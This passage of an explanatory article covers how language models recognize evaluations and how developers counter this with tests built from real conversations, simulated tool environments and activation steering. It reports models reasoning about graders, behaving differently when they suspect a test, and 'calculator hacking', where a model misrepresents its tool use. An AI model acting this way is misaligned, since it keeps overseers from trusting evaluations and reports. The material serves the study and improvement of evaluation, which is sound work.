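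Nayan and colleagues argue that the internal signal persists when the format changes. A probe on Gemma 2 9B still scored at least 0.98 on rewritten questions, although the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. However, the rewrites in that comparison only added a passage before or after each question, so the probe could still use any cue in the original question.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on format and more on context when recognizing tests. Tests and real conversations can also differ in which model wrote the responses, so a model could score well at telling them apart by recognizing another model's style. *EvalDetectBench* identifies and corrects for this problem.

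Sensitivity to format is easier for evaluators to handle than sensitivity to a cue they haven't noticed and so can't deliberately vary. If a model refuses harmful requests only when they look like exam questions, the evaluation is still misleading, but evaluators can make format a factor and rewrite the requests as casual messages.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can avoid many such cues by starting with real inputs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The company removes identifying information from a ChatGPT conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has an unreleased model write the next response. Like any sampling of real inputs, this method needs no list of variables. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes this method alongside fixed tests,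 monitoring and adversarial audits.

To see whether these conversations look like tests, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write the responses. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each conversation came from an evaluation, and another checked the first model's reasoning for "metagaming", meaning thoughts about how someone will oversee or grade it.

| Source of the conversation | Judged to be an evaluation | Metagaming |
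|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Real conversation with a new response | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 29.06% |

The copy that recognized the traditional tests relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The conversations with new responses contained such cues only when a real user had put them there.

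This is strong evidence that the method removes the obvious cues, but the experiment didn't include a cue that could matter before a release. GPT-5.2 continued conversations in which it had also written the earlier responses. When OpenAI tests a new model, an older model has written those responses, and the new model might detect that they don't sound like its own. It might also detect that a conversation is several months old. Equal detection rates show only that GPT-5.2 found no useful cue when asked, and a future model might still find one.

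Comparing forecasts with what happens after release is a better check, because it measures behavior directly. The researchers did this for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. In 13 cases, the rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models and the researchers could compare the new method with an older one, which used prompts that had caused trouble before. The new method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the older method in 7. For GPT-5.4, though, the new method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

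The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. A simulation built from real conversations can therefore look realistic but still differ from real use in a way that changes the model's behavior.

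Outside testers can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) propose. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

### More realistic environments

Reusing conversations is harder when the model acts as an agent. A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. OpenAI can't let an unreleased model repeat these calls on live systems, because it could do the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

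They tried this on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. Another model received the real and simulated continuations of each session and had to choose the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had them all, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That result is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 acted as both the simulator and the model that tried to tell the difference, so it may have overlooked errors that it made itself. The agent in the simulated sessions was the newer GPT-5.5, which might notice them. The researchers also spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both roles, and a new kind of task could contain cues that neither role had dealt with.

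### Suppressing representations of being in a test

Developers with access to a model's activations can leave the test as it is and try to change how the model interprets it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers looked at features of the kind that sparse autoencoders extract, and suppressed some that had become more prominent during alignment training, including one for fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, as we would expect if it had behaved well partly because it recognized the tests.

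A feature for "fake or suspicious content" might also help a model recognize a scam or a user with bad intentions. Suppressing it could then increase misbehavior by making the model too trusting, even if the model's belief about whether it was being tested had no effect.

Later results fit this explanation at least as well. Anthropic also suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the system card, the model then cooperated more with human misuse and harmful instructions, but its rates of deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. A model that had merely stopped suspecting its users might behave the same way. Developers could check by suppressing the same representations in real conversations where the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If misbehavior rises there too,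 the intervention is changing something besides the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

Nayan and colleagues shifted activations in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B along a direction that separates evaluation prompts from real ones. Shifting toward "real use" reduced the attack success rate on 200 harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and shifting toward "evaluation" increased it by the same amount. Shifts along random directions had no such effect, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the result. But the direction may also reflect differences in format or topic between the two sets of prompts. The effect is the reverse of the one in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a model will behave worse when it believes a situation is real.

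### What a null result would establish

Suppose the bank's testers switch to real applications, but something in their setup still makes the model recognize a test 95% of the time. The flaw affects 2% of the sound applications that the model takes for real, so the failure rate in testing is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%. In 149 tests, the testers have a 14% chance of seeing a failure, instead of the 95% chance they would have if the model took every application for real.

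They might try to measure the effect of awareness by adding a line that says the application is part of a test. Because the model usually recognizes the test without that line, adding it could at most lower the failure rate from 0.1% to zero, a change they would almost certainly miss. They could then conclude that the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test, although that belief determines whether the flaw appears.

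If suppressing a representation doesn't change the model's behavior, the behavior may not depend on recognizing tests, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong representation. They can check for the second problem, as Nayan and colleagues did, by measuring whether the model has become worse at telling tests from real use. A drop in how often the model mentions tests isn't enough evidence, because Hobbhahn warns that a fix may make test awareness less visible without making it less common.

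Finding no failures in a large set of real conversations is more informative. If the model can't tell these conversations from current use and the judge is reliable, the rule of three applies, so finding no failures in a million independently drawn conversations gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about three in a million. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, among others, so a bound from their sample wouldn't cover those uses.
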